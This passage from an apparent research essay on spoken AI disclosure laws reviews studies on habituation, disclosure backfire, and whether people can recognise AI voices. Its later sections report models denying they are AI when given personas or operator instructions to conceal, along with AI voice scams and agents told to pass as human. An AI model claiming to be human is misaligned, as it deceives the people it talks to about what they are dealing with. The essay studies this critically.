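The closest parallel to a spoken AI disclosure is probably the Miranda warning, which American police give suspects before questioning. It too is usually spoken to someone who has other things on their mind. In two large surveys cited by Ben-Shahar and Schneider, researchers collected 945 different versions from 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words and averaging 96. Researchers in the same line of work estimated that people can probably process fewer than 75 words. When researchers asked detainees to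 paraphrase each provision right after hearing it, only 38.5 per cent showed good comprehension of the easily worded ones.

The claims agent's greeting is eleven words long, so overload in the ordinary sense hardly applies. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a related difficulty that does apply, which they call the accumulation problem. Each disclosure competes for attention with all the others, and lawmakers consider them one at a time.

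Ben-Shahar (2014) gives the example of American mortgages in a summary of the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, tested and redesigned its disclosure form until it scored well in the laboratory. At a real closing, that form is one of at least fifty the borrower gets.

An AI notice could easily get lost in the first twenty seconds of a phone call, when a company may already announce that it records calls, mention its privacy policy and ask the caller to have a policy number ready. Ben-Shahar and Schneider predict that a simple disclosure will itself grow, because each new mishap prompts lawmakers to add a line. AI notices have begun to grow this way. The European Commission wants an AI agent that contacts people on a user's behalf to say whom it acts for, and California requires companion chatbots to suggest a break to children.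 Each addition is defensible, but a longer greeting makes the AI notice harder to pick out.

### Why people stop noticing

The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, began by using brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to on-screen warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight.

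They then tested whether behaviour followed. On each of 15 weekdays, 102 students used their own Android phones to download three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store showed a written list of the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had quizzed them to check that they knew which four. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47.

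Both groups began by rejecting 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging warning rejected 55 per cent, and those with the changing one rejected 76 per cent. The researchers estimated that each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7 per cent. Over the 71 warnings the average student saw, that would reduce the odds to about a seventh of their starting level. Each changing warning cut the odds by about 1.2 per cent, which would leave them at a little over two-fifths. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a risky app at the next one.

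How far this habituation carries over to AI disclosures depends on how often someone hears the notice. A New Yorker who talks to a companion app once a day would hear about 70 opening notices in ten weeks. The day between notices should slow habituation. But spoken notices may be easier to ignore because they require no response, while the students had to tap a button to get past each warning.

The woman who calls her travel insurer twice a year won't hear its notice often enough to tire of it, but other notices may already have made her tire of it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) gave 600 people a five-minute online task sorting pictures. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, and others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 routine notices about their score. Habituation to the routine notices carried over to the security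 warning, even though people were seeing it for the first time, and it carried over more when the two looked alike. The researchers ruled out fatigue by showing some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three later experiments, two in the field and one in a brain scanner, that confirmed the effect. Making the warning look different from ordinary notices, or requiring a different response to it, reduced the carry-over.

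All of this is about things people see. If hearing works similarly, callers may tune out an AI notice just as they tune out "this call may be recorded for quality and training purposes", which they have heard in some form hundreds of times. The risk is greatest if the notice comes at the same point in the call and in the same even tone. A company could easily make it stand out by putting it in its own sentence and pausing after it.

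A security warning fails completely if the user ignores it, but someone who tunes out the seventieth notice that her companion app is an AI still knows that it is one. Habituation is therefore more likely to make that fact less prominent in her mind than to make her forget it. The loss is worse for a caller who doesn't know she is talking to an AI, because the notice she tunes out may be the only one she gets.

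### Information that doesn't bear on the decision

People can read a disclosure, understand it and still have no use for it. A disclosure rule works only if it gets more people to read the contract and reading it changes what they do. Marotta-Wurgler tested both conditions in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, using records of software shoppers' clicks. Displaying the licence more prominently barely raised the number of readers, and readers were equally likely to buy however much the terms favoured the seller. Since so few people read licences, these readers are probably an unusual group, but they are presumably the people most interested in the terms.

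Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosures often fail because people facing a complicated choice look for one thing they can judge. Borrowers ask whether they can afford the monthly payment, so the annual percentage rate, which lenders must disclose in a uniform way, hardly affects their decision. Similarly, between 78 and 96 per cent of suspects waive their Miranda rights, partly because many hope they can go home if they cooperate. Education doesn't seem to help much. In the 1960s, the FBI gave Yale staff and students the warnings, then politely questioned them at home about a draft protest. They all waived their rights and regretted it once somebody explained what that meant.

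High waiver rates show that most people can hear a short spoken warning at the moment of decision and still do what they would have done without it. The rates don't prove that the warnings are useless, since some suspects fully understand them and want to talk.

Outside frauds such as the cloned-voice ransom call, the most serious of the five problems for an AI identity disclosure is probably that it leaves out what people need to know to make a decision. A woman deciding whether to buy a more expensive travel policy needs to know what it covers, what it costs and whether the agent has instructions to push it, and "I'm an AI assistant" tells her none of that. Similarly, in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's text-chat experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions helped people resist persuasion, but the AI label did not.

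When the caller shares her father's diagnosis, she needs to know where the information goes and who can use it later. A human clerk would have typed it into the insurer's computer too. The AI notice could even distract her from this, if she concludes that she has heard the important disclosure and needn't ask about anything else. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that patients have limited attention, and that mandatory notices use up some that could have gone to learning how to take their medicine.

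### When disclosure backfires

Some disclosures leave people worse off than no disclosure would. The best-known evidence concerns advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a broker who earns commission on what she recommends. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people did not discount such an adviser's advice as much as they should, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. After disclosing, advisers felt morally entitled to exaggerate, and they also had a strategic reason to, because they expected clients to discount their advice.

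A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. A jar holds $20 in coins, and an adviser who earns a bonus if her client guesses high says that it holds $24. The client suspects nothing and guesses $24. Then a law makes the adviser disclose the bonus. She now says $30, reasoning that the client has been warned. The client is more sceptical and takes off $3 for the bonus, but still guesses $27, which is $7 too high instead of $4.

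Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested the two motives directly and found that both could make advice more biased. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment with actual coin jars and advisers who had reputations to protect. They also concluded that mandatory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Psychologists have also found that a disclosure can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it.

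Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, and that in some experiments feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm from disclosure. They argue that the encouraging results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their argument is plausible, but Cain helped discover the perverse effect, so he isn't a neutral judge of studies that fail to find it.

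It is not obvious how any of this applies to the AI on the insurance call, which has no conscience for a disclosure to ease. The people who write its instructions do, and they may feel freer to give it a warmer voice, more sympathetic murmurs or a harder sales pitch because callers are told five seconds in that they are talking to an AI. They also have the strategic motive if they expect callers to be wary of an AI. The conflict-of-interest experiments don't test this, because the same person disclosed the conflict and gave the advice.

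The law gives companies a more concrete reason to treat the notice as legal protection. American courts can strike out a contract term that is both oppressive and hidden from the consumer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that once a company has made the required disclosure, the term no longer counts as hidden, so a notice that nobody absorbed can keep the term enforceable. California's bot law similarly protects a company whose bot discloses that it is a bot and then misleads people in other ways, though other consumer laws may still apply. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry more broadly that lawmakers who have required a disclosure will consider the problem dealt with and not attempt anything more difficult.

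### The case for disclosure, and the restaurant grades

Critics think Ben-Shahar and Schneider claim too much. *Defending Disclosure*, a review in The Regulatory Review, accuses them of ignoring many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, asks why they attack only mandated disclosure when companies' own fine print exploits the same weaknesses in readers. She also asks whether people facing bad contract terms would be left on their own if lawmakers gave up on disclosure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are not entirely consistent either. Early in their article they call failure inherent in the technique of mandated disclosure, but at the end they deny that it is inherent in any system of providing information.

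*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) is the most useful review because it covers both how disclosures fail and how they can help. Loewenstein had helped to find the perverse effects, and he and his co-authors accept that limited attention, and people's tendency to attend to what they want to hear, can weaken or reverse a disclosure's effect. But they also found that disclosures often change the companies that make them more than the people who receive them, sometimes for the better. They recommend simple, standardised and vivid formats, or ones that let people compare themselves with others.

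Restaurant hygiene grades have all of those qualities except the last. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their latest inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in a 2003 study that restaurants' revenue responded to their hygiene only after the grades were introduced, and that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the grades as a success.

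The health result is now in serious doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with better data and could not confirm it. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before the grades, so admissions there would have fallen even without them. The same method showed the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, a comparison over a few years can easily produce a false result.

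Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but reported that the decline is large only relative to central and northern California. It is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the most important comparison because the whole region had the outbreak. The present evidence therefore does not support citing the 20 per cent figure.

The evidence that diners and restaurants respond to grades is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that when Yelp posted hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A separate on-screen alert, shown only for restaurants with poor conditions, cut purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that got the alert became less likely to get another. But the Transparency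 Policy Project, which is generally favourable to the grades, notes that scores crept upwards in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

A hygiene grade is more useful than an AI notice because it separates good restaurants from bad ones and reaches diners at the door, when they can still go elsewhere. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study transparency policies, have argued along these lines that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make and when companies notice how people respond.

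If every phone line carried an AI notice, the notice wouldn't help callers tell one line from another, just as a hygiene alert on every restaurant wouldn't help diners choose. The notice would be more useful if callers could act on it, most simply by asking for a person. Companies might then respond too. An insurer that saw a third of its callers ask for a human would have a reason to improve the agent or hire more clerks. If no human is available, a caller who needs a claim paid can only carry on with the AI or hang up with the claim unpaid.

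The timing is harder to fix. A diner reads the grade seconds before choosing where to eat, but the caller hears that she is talking to an AI before she has any decision to make. The offer of a new policy and the question about her father's diagnosis come about twenty-four minutes later.

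## Whether people find out: opening notices, their own ears, and asking

A caller has to learn that she is talking to an AI before she can remember it for twenty-four minutes. The agent can tell her at the start, she can work it out from how it sounds, or she can ask. Researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether people can recognize an AI voice and how AIs answer when asked, but they have hardly tested the opening notice, which most of the laws rely on.

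### Taking in the opening notice

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many callers notice a spoken AI disclosure or can recall it after the call. Nor does anyone seem to have compared different wordings, speeds or positions in the greeting. So the 90 per cent in the five-link chain is still a guess, and the evidence that bears on it is indirect.

Asking callers afterwards whether they heard a notice would not be enough. In text chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 29.5 per cent of people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one. If callers who missed a notice made the same mistake as often, and 60 per cent of all callers said they had heard it, only about 43 per cent would actually have heard it (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.295 ≈ 0.60). A sound study would need a second group of callers who get no notice, and would ask both groups who they had been talking to.

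Survey companies could run that study now. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that gave 104 members of a US opinion panel a 30-minute telephone survey of 123 questions. The survey was slightly longer than the call to the travel insurer. A company could randomly vary the opening sentence and ask respondents at the end of the call who had interviewed them.

There is slight evidence that some people do take the notice in. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites 2024 research in which people who knew the interviewer was an AI seemed less patient with slow replies, and some remarked on the wait. This suggests that they connected the pauses with what they knew about the speaker.

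Hang-ups would complicate any measurement. *AI Telephone Surveying* cites an older comparison in which 24 per cent of people broke off a survey run by an automated phone system and 2 per cent broke off one run by a human interviewer. If an AI notice has even a weak version of that effect, some of the people who understood it best will hang up before anyone can ask them about it. This matters less for an insurer, because its callers need something and tend to stay on the line.

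People can also fail to hear speech because they are attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. *The dual system model of distraction*, a review, describes an experiment in which participants heard a recorded scene with two conversations, one between two women and one between two men, and followed one of the conversations. Another man walked through the scene repeating "I am a gorilla", and the review treats the result as evidence that people can fail to notice even this. In another experiment, only one of the non-musicians counting drum beats noticed an electric guitar solo in the last 20 seconds, while more than half of the non-musicians in a control group mentioned it.

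In both experiments the missed sound competed with other sounds, whereas an AI notice normally plays with no other sound on the line. The insurer's caller is more likely to miss the notice because the greeting ends in "What happened?" and she is already thinking about her answer. The gorilla experiment is a reason to doubt that everyone hears the notice, but we can't use it to estimate how many people don't.

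Speaking speed probably matters too. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 video calls between people and AI agents. The agents spoke about 153 words a minute and the people about 104. At the agents' speed, "I'm an AI assistant" lasts just over a second and a half, and a cough could cover the two syllables of "AI" that make it a disclosure.

"Virtual assistant" is longer but less clear, because it is also a job title for people who do clerical work remotely. A caller could hear every word and still think she was talking to a person. "Automated assistant" is better, though some callers will expect a recorded menu and be puzzled when the assistant asks a sensible follow-up question. To be safe, a company could say "artificial intelligence" in full or add "not a person".

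A different speaker can also take over the call after the notice. Listeners often fail to detect large changes in what they hear, including changes in speech, even with as few as four sources of sound, according to *The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up*. The effect is probably smaller on the phone, where one voice speaks at a time. People also detect changes that involve a human voice better than other changes, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Processing of Auditory Scenes in Children with Autism*.

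But a caller who hears the voice change still doesn't know whether the new speaker is a person or an AI. If a clerk opens the call and passes her to an AI for the renewal, she will expect a new voice, and she gets no notice unless the AI says what it is. People also mistake humans for AI, and one of the Reddit threads collected for *RealityTest* is about call-centre workers who are tired of it.

Someone who joins a call late has missed the opening notice. If the woman hands the phone to her husband at minute 12 so that he can explain what the doctor said, he knows only what she tells him. There appears to be no research on this, although it must happen on a large share of calls about family illness. An agent that can tell voices apart could introduce itself again when a new person starts speaking.

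### Working it out by ear

When the agent gives no notice, or the caller misses it, she has to judge by ear whether she is talking to an AI. People seem very good at this in one recent study and very bad at it in two others, and the difference has a lot to do with how the researchers asked.

Barrington and colleagues told 200 paid participants, recruited online, that they would join a video call with a study representative. The representative was an AI agent with a synthetic face and voice, instructed to pass as human. Depending on the scenario, the pair chatted, held a mock interview for a teaching job, planned a birthday party or made up a story one sentence at a time. Calls averaged about eleven minutes. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent of participants said they had recognised the AI within 10 seconds, and another 13 per cent within 30 seconds. Three per cent said it took them more than five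 minutes, and 1 per cent never realised.

A phone caller would have far fewer cues. Five of the seven cues participants mentioned most often were visual: unnatural movement, odd facial expressions, a face that looked too perfect, a mouth out of sync with the words, and a bobbing head. The other two were the tone and pattern of the voice, and slow replies. The agents took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, and in one case more than 36 seconds. That is slow even compared with the phone systems that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested. Participants rated the agents' sound the most realistic overall and gave the picture the most poor ratings.

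The reported timings may also mislead. The researchers told participants that they had talked to an AI before asking how long they took to realise it. People who have just learned an answer tend to remember earlier doubts as knowledge, and few like to admit mistaking a machine for a person. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" also wrote that the cues gave the agent away "from the very beginning". In the casual-chat scenario, the researchers' suggested greeting runs to about sixty words, or 24 seconds at the agents' usual speed, so anyone who recognised the AI within 10 seconds did so well before the greeting ended. That is believable when a strangely moving mouth is on the screen, but it would be surprising on the phone.

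Every participant talked to an AI, so nobody knows how many would have mistaken a human partner for one. The researchers also left 63 of their 263 valid recordings out of the dataset, and their screening software had most often flagged recordings in which somebody shared personal details. If participants who believed the agent was human talked more freely about themselves, the final 200 recordings include too few of them. The software also flagged details that the agents had invented, so this bias may be small. The dataset includes full transcripts, and participants who knew would sometimes have said so during the call, so someone could check the timings independently.

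Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, avoided some of these problems by running a Turing test, in which a judge decides whether a speaker is a human or a machine. They recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, usually for 20 to 60 seconds, and mixed these recordings with conversations between humans and with scripted conversations read by speech-synthesis software. In an online game, 397 players made 2,968 judgements. A system passed if players took it for human more than half the time. None did, and the rates ranged from 7 to 31 per cent. Players recognised human speakers as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

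Players recognised the systems more by how they spoke than by what they said. The systems' rhythm was too regular, they rarely used fillers such as "um" or took audible breaths, and they responded to ordinary remarks with too much enthusiasm. The synthesised readings of scripts fooled players about 36 per cent of the time, more often than most of the live systems did. A synthetic voice can therefore sound fairly human when it reads a script of a human conversation.

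Spotting a machine was easier in this test than on a real call because the players knew that some speakers were machines and won points for identifying them, whereas the insurer's caller is thinking about her father. But the researchers also made it harder by evening out the pauses and the volume, which removed the slow replies that might have alerted a caller. All the systems date from September 2025 or earlier, and full-duplex models have since removed some of the stiffness that made them recognizable as machines.

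Voice AI was well behind text AI at passing as human at that point. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* found that people in live typed chats judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a persona. An AI can make more kinds of mistakes in speech than in text, so a caller had a better chance of recognising one than someone typing to a chatbot.

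Newer tests of short recordings are more discouraging. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of a study whose full paper dates from July 2026, reports on 4,100 US adults who each heard one recording or read one transcript, most of which were of a scam call. The recordings came from six AI voice models or from humans. People who heard an AI voice identified it correctly 70.3 per cent of the time, but those who heard a human voice were right only 24.3 to 45.8 per cent of the time.

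In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 listeners judged 10- to 15-second openings of scam calls, and they also mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI. The researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for humans and machines, and listeners who took hesitation as a sign of a real person were often wrong. Listeners were fairly confident even when they were wrong.

| Test | What people heard | AI voices they judged to be AI | Human voices they judged to be AI |
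|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Conversations, usually 20 to 60 seconds | 84% | 30% |
| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Scam openings, 10 to 15 seconds | At most 2 of 8 clips, by majority | 5 of 8 clips, by majority |
| *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* | One recorded call each | 70% | 54% to 76% |

The last two columns need to be read together, because a listener who calls every voice AI would score 100 per cent on the AI voices without being able to tell them from human ones. In the phishing study, people judged 70 per cent of AI voices and about 65 per cent of human voices to be AI. At those rates, if half of all unexpected calls came from an AI, someone who judged a caller to be AI would be right about 52 per cent of the time (0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.65) ≈ 0.52), close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

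Findings also differ on whether experience with AI helps. Li and colleagues found that the players most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. In the phishing study, people who never used AI were about three points better at spotting AI voices than people who used it often. One plausible reason is that Li's players heard whole conversations. Someone who talks to AI every day would know its conversational habits, such as calling a holiday plan a fantastic choice, but that knowledge is little use for judging a voice that reads out a scam. Li's players were also volunteers in a game with a public leaderboard, while the phishing study used a representative sample of American internet users.

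The caller on the insurance call probably has a better chance of noticing the AI than people who judge a clip, because she is in a conversation and it lasts 25 minutes. That gives the AI many opportunities to reply too slowly or sympathise too neatly. None of these audio tests lasted more than about a minute, so how much the extra time helps is unknown. The Brisbane radio host did recognise "Daniel" as an AI, but only after several minutes.

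### Asking the AI

*RealityTest* surveyed a representative sample of 503 UK adults in March 2026, and 62.6 per cent said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. If people can suspect from listening that they are talking to an AI but can't be sure, they need to be able to ask and get a true answer. European providers and some American companies now have a duty to give one.

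Gausen and colleagues tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. They wrote 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?" and "Am I talking to a computer program right now?". They paired each with 35 versions of the instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation begins, and ran each pairing ten times, for 7,000 cases. For speech, six synthetic voices read each question aloud, which raised the total to 42,000. They tested six models in text and two of those, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the voice company Hume's EVI, in speech. Another AI model sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human, and its labels matched those of human graders on 99 per cent of a sample of 200.

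When instructed only to be a helpful assistant, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though Hume's EVI did so much less often. Adding a persona with just a name, an age and a sex cut the rate to under half in most of the text models, and a longer description generally cut it further. None of these personas included an instruction to hide being an AI. The models played the part, with answers such as "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy."

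This result matters most for ordinary companies. An insurer that gives its agent a name like Hannah and a warm manner isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it may have halved the chance that a caller who asks whether the agent is an AI will get a truthful answer. A false answer also does more damage than silence, because a caller who was suspicious enough to ask will stop suspecting.

When the operator instructed the model to conceal that it was an AI, disclosure in text fell below 1.5 per cent for every model. Adding an instruction to disclose when asked helped in some conditions, but where it conflicted with the instruction to conceal, the disclosure rate stayed below 25 per cent and was often zero.

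Speech had no consistent effect on disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while EVI did so sometimes more often and sometimes less. Two models are too few to generalize from, and both are old by the standards of the field. The questions were all in English, and each was the first thing the user said, so the results don't cover someone who asks 25 minutes into a call.

*RealityTest*, which shares its lead researchers with the earlier study, filled some of these gaps three months later. It tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in five languages, using questions that people had typed or spoken. The models played a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, and had no instructions about disclosure. When asked directly, they clearly disclosed that they were AI 8 to 92 per cent of the time in text and 10 to 57 per cent in speech. For the four models tested in both,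 the rate was 1 to 10 points lower in speech.

Some newer models disclosed more often than older ones, but not all did. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13 per cent of text cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 92 per cent, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in 66 per cent. Google's models were among the lowest in both text and speech. Given the gap between the two OpenAI models, developers seem able to achieve a high rate by training for it. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from close to 90 per cent when it had no role to play to below 5 per cent when it was given a single instruction to conceal that it was an AI.

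The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. In speech, differences between questions accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in whether a model disclosed that it was an AI, and differences between models for 10 per cent. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed less than half the time for some phrasings. If two people use different words to ask the same insurer's agent whether it is an AI, one may get the truth and the other may not, and neither can know whose wording worked.

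*RealityTest* also has the only evidence on whether the answer changes as a conversation goes on. The researchers asked the three best models in text and the three best in speech the question after 0, 5, 10 and 20 turns of conversation, with another AI playing the user. There was no general trend. The same model could become much more honest, much less honest or neither, depending on the topic, though OpenAI's GPT-Audio speech models showed a worrying tendency to disclose less.

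In the video calls that Barrington and colleagues recorded, each side took about 22 turns in roughly eleven minutes. At that rate, twenty turns take about five minutes if both speakers' turns count, or ten if only one speaker's do. How an agent answers at minute 25 is still untested.

People also don't ask the way testers do. *RealityTest* asked 784 participants in 49 countries what they would say next in a set of imagined conversations to find out whether they were talking to a human. Only 30.9 per cent of the 3,152 replies were direct questions, a category that included "Can I speak to a real person please?" Another 18 per cent probed for a life story, as in "Are you married?", and 10.7 per cent set a task that a machine might fail, such as a video call. A few tried to trick the system into revealing itself. The remaining 37.3 per cent did not probe. Some of these ended the conversation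 or tried to check that the organisation was genuine, and others came from people who had misunderstood the exercise.

Under the rules that Gausen and colleagues propose, an AI need not disclose when someone asks about its childhood or its cats, because a role-playing character may legitimately have both. Callers who ask such indirect questions may therefore get a false answer. Among 100 callers who suspect an AI and try to find out, if 31 ask directly and a speech model discloses 10 to 57 per cent of the time, between 3 and 18 get a clear answer. The figure for an insurance line is probably higher, since people asked directly more often in customer-service scenarios than in others, and a caller can ask again. It would still be well below the figure assumed in a law that relies on people asking.

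Asking also helps only people who already suspect something, as Gausen and colleagues accept. They reply that honest models would still hinder scammers, who would have to risk being asked or make the effort to suppress the answer, and that public campaigns could teach people to ask. The argument about scammers is weak at present, because they found that a one-sentence instruction is enough to suppress the answer. It would become a good argument if developers trained models to disclose that they are AI regardless of the operator's instructions, as the researchers recommend.

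The objection is also weaker for service calls than it sounds. Most British adults have already wondered whether they were talking to a machine, and the listeners in the phishing study suspected more than half of the human voices they heard. These people lack a way to check, and a truthful answer would give them one. It would reassure callers who wrongly suspect a human clerk of being an AI and inform those whose suspicion is right. It would also let a companion user who has lost track confirm, out of character, that they are still talking to an AI.

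The objection does hold for the grandmother who hears her grandson's voice begging for ransom money. She has no reason to wonder whether the voice is AI, and because the scammer controls the AI's instructions, it may lie even if she asks. A question only her real grandson could answer would protect her better, such as "Where did we last see each other?", which *RealityTest* classifies as an indirect query. It works against both AI and human impostors.

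## Whether the knowledge stays in mind as a voice conversation goes on

Even if the woman calling her travel insurer takes in the opening disclosure, she may have forgotten that she is talking to an AI by the time the AI tries to sell her a policy, or she may know it but not be thinking about it. Forgetting is probably rare. Knowing it without thinking about it may be common, but nobody seems to have measured either minute by minute in a spoken conversation. Most of the evidence comes from older experiments on how people treat computers and from trials in which people talked to chatbots for weeks.

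### Forgetting is probably rare

The caller has only one fact to remember, and people usually remember who they have just been talking to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's text-chat experiment, nearly everyone knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, but they had exchanged at most six turns with it.

Much longer use doesn't seem to confuse people about what AI is, but it does change how AI seems to them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on a text model, Llama 3.1, whose internal activity was adjusted so that some participants got a warm version that tried to build a relationship with them and others got a cold, formal one. At the end, people who had used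 the warm versions scored AI 11 points higher on whether it seems conscious than those who had used the cold ones. On whether AI really is conscious, the difference was 5 points, and most participants still thought that it wasn't.

The impression therefore changed about twice as much as the considered belief. This is only indirect evidence about disclosure, because all participants knew their own partner was an AI. But it is what we would expect if people keep the knowledge while being somewhat less influenced by it.

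The insurer's caller is more likely than these participants were to forget that she is talking to an AI, because she didn't choose to talk to one and learned that she was from a sentence that lasted a second and a half. She may also forget after the call. Memory researchers have long found that people can remember what they heard but forget who said it, which they call a source-monitoring error. A week later, she may tell a friend that "the woman at the insurer" recommended the more expensive policy.

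People may remember a fact and still not act on it. The students in Vance and colleagues' app-store study knew which permissions were risky, but after three weeks of seeing the same warning, they installed many of the apps that requested those permissions.

### Treating a machine as a person while knowing better

People may respond socially to machines without meaning to. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people "mindlessly" applied social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes. Nass and colleagues had developed this theory, called "Computers Are Social Actors", in the 1990s.

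The founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. The students next rated its performance. People tend to give a kinder rating when the person they are judging asks for it, and the students did the same for the computer. Those who entered their ratings on the computer that had taught them scored it 5.6 on average, while those who used an identical computer in another room scored it 4.5. Each group had only ten students.

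The theory doesn't require anyone to mistake the computer for a person. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, a recent paper that draws on the theory, notes that people in the early experiments were polite to computers and stereotyped them by gender even when they were fully aware that they were dealing with computers. An opening disclosure would therefore give the insurer's caller the same knowledge those people had, which didn't stop them from responding socially.

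Nass and Byron Reeves attributed the effect to evolution. For almost all of human history, only living things behaved socially, so people accept what seems real and have to make an effort to doubt it. "It is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic," they wrote. The argument is stronger for speech, since until recently almost anything that could hold a conversation was a person. If they are right, a one-sentence disclosure at the start of a call can't do much, because every later turn prompts the same automatic response.

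The main objection is that the response fades as a machine becomes familiar. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average score of 5.7. An experiment of this size should easily have found a difference as large as the original. Heyselaar concluded that the theory may hold only for new technology, and that people could stop treating chatbots and robots as social partners within a generation.

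*One size fits all?*, a study that gave people a standard test of social consideration, also found that they did not treat robots as considerately as they treat humans. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests a possible reason. As people spend more time with machines, they may develop separate habits for dealing with them, which replace the habits they use with other people. The insurer's caller has some of these habits from years of using phone menus, so she starts the call in clipped phrases. She drops these habits because the voice doesn't behave like a phone menu.

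However, Heyselaar's result doesn't transfer easily to a voice agent. Like the original, the experiment used a computer with as few human qualities as possible. It had no voice or pictures and referred to itself as "this computer". Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants today might assume that computers share everything online, in which case they may have been equally polite on both machines. A voice agent that says "mhmm" at the right moment gives people far more to respond to than a 1990s desktop computer did, and people have had much less time to get used to it. Developers also keep changing voice agents, which may prevent people from getting used to them.

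### What a voice adds

A voice carries intonation, accent and emotion, which text mostly leaves out. According to Gausen and colleagues, listeners automatically treat these as signs of who is speaking and what the speaker intends. They cite research in which synthetic speech gave people a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when those people knew the system was artificial. Turn-taking probably strengthens this impression, because a timely reply that fits the caller's tone suggests that somebody was listening.

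Experiments disagree on how speaking to a machine affects what people say. In a 1997 experiment at Stanford, people answered questions whose honest answers were not the flattering ones. Those who spoke to a computer gave more cautious and socially acceptable answers than those who used a mouse, a keyboard or handwriting, as if someone were in the room. But an experiment that tested speaking and listening separately found that people were more willing to share personal information with an app when they talked to it than when they typed. Hearing the app's voice did not make it seem more human or trustworthy than reading its words did. Speaking may therefore affect callers more than hearing a voice does.

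Two analyses of ChatGPT use also seem to contradict each other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 text and voice conversations from late 2024 to look for signs of emotional involvement, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

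The same collaboration also ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It assigned people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, either in text, with a professional-sounding voice or with an emotionally engaging one. Among the 981 people who finished, those using text showed the most emotion and disclosed the most about themselves. The researchers suggest that typing is more private than speaking, especially when other people are around. A caller may hold back for the same reason when someone is in the next room.

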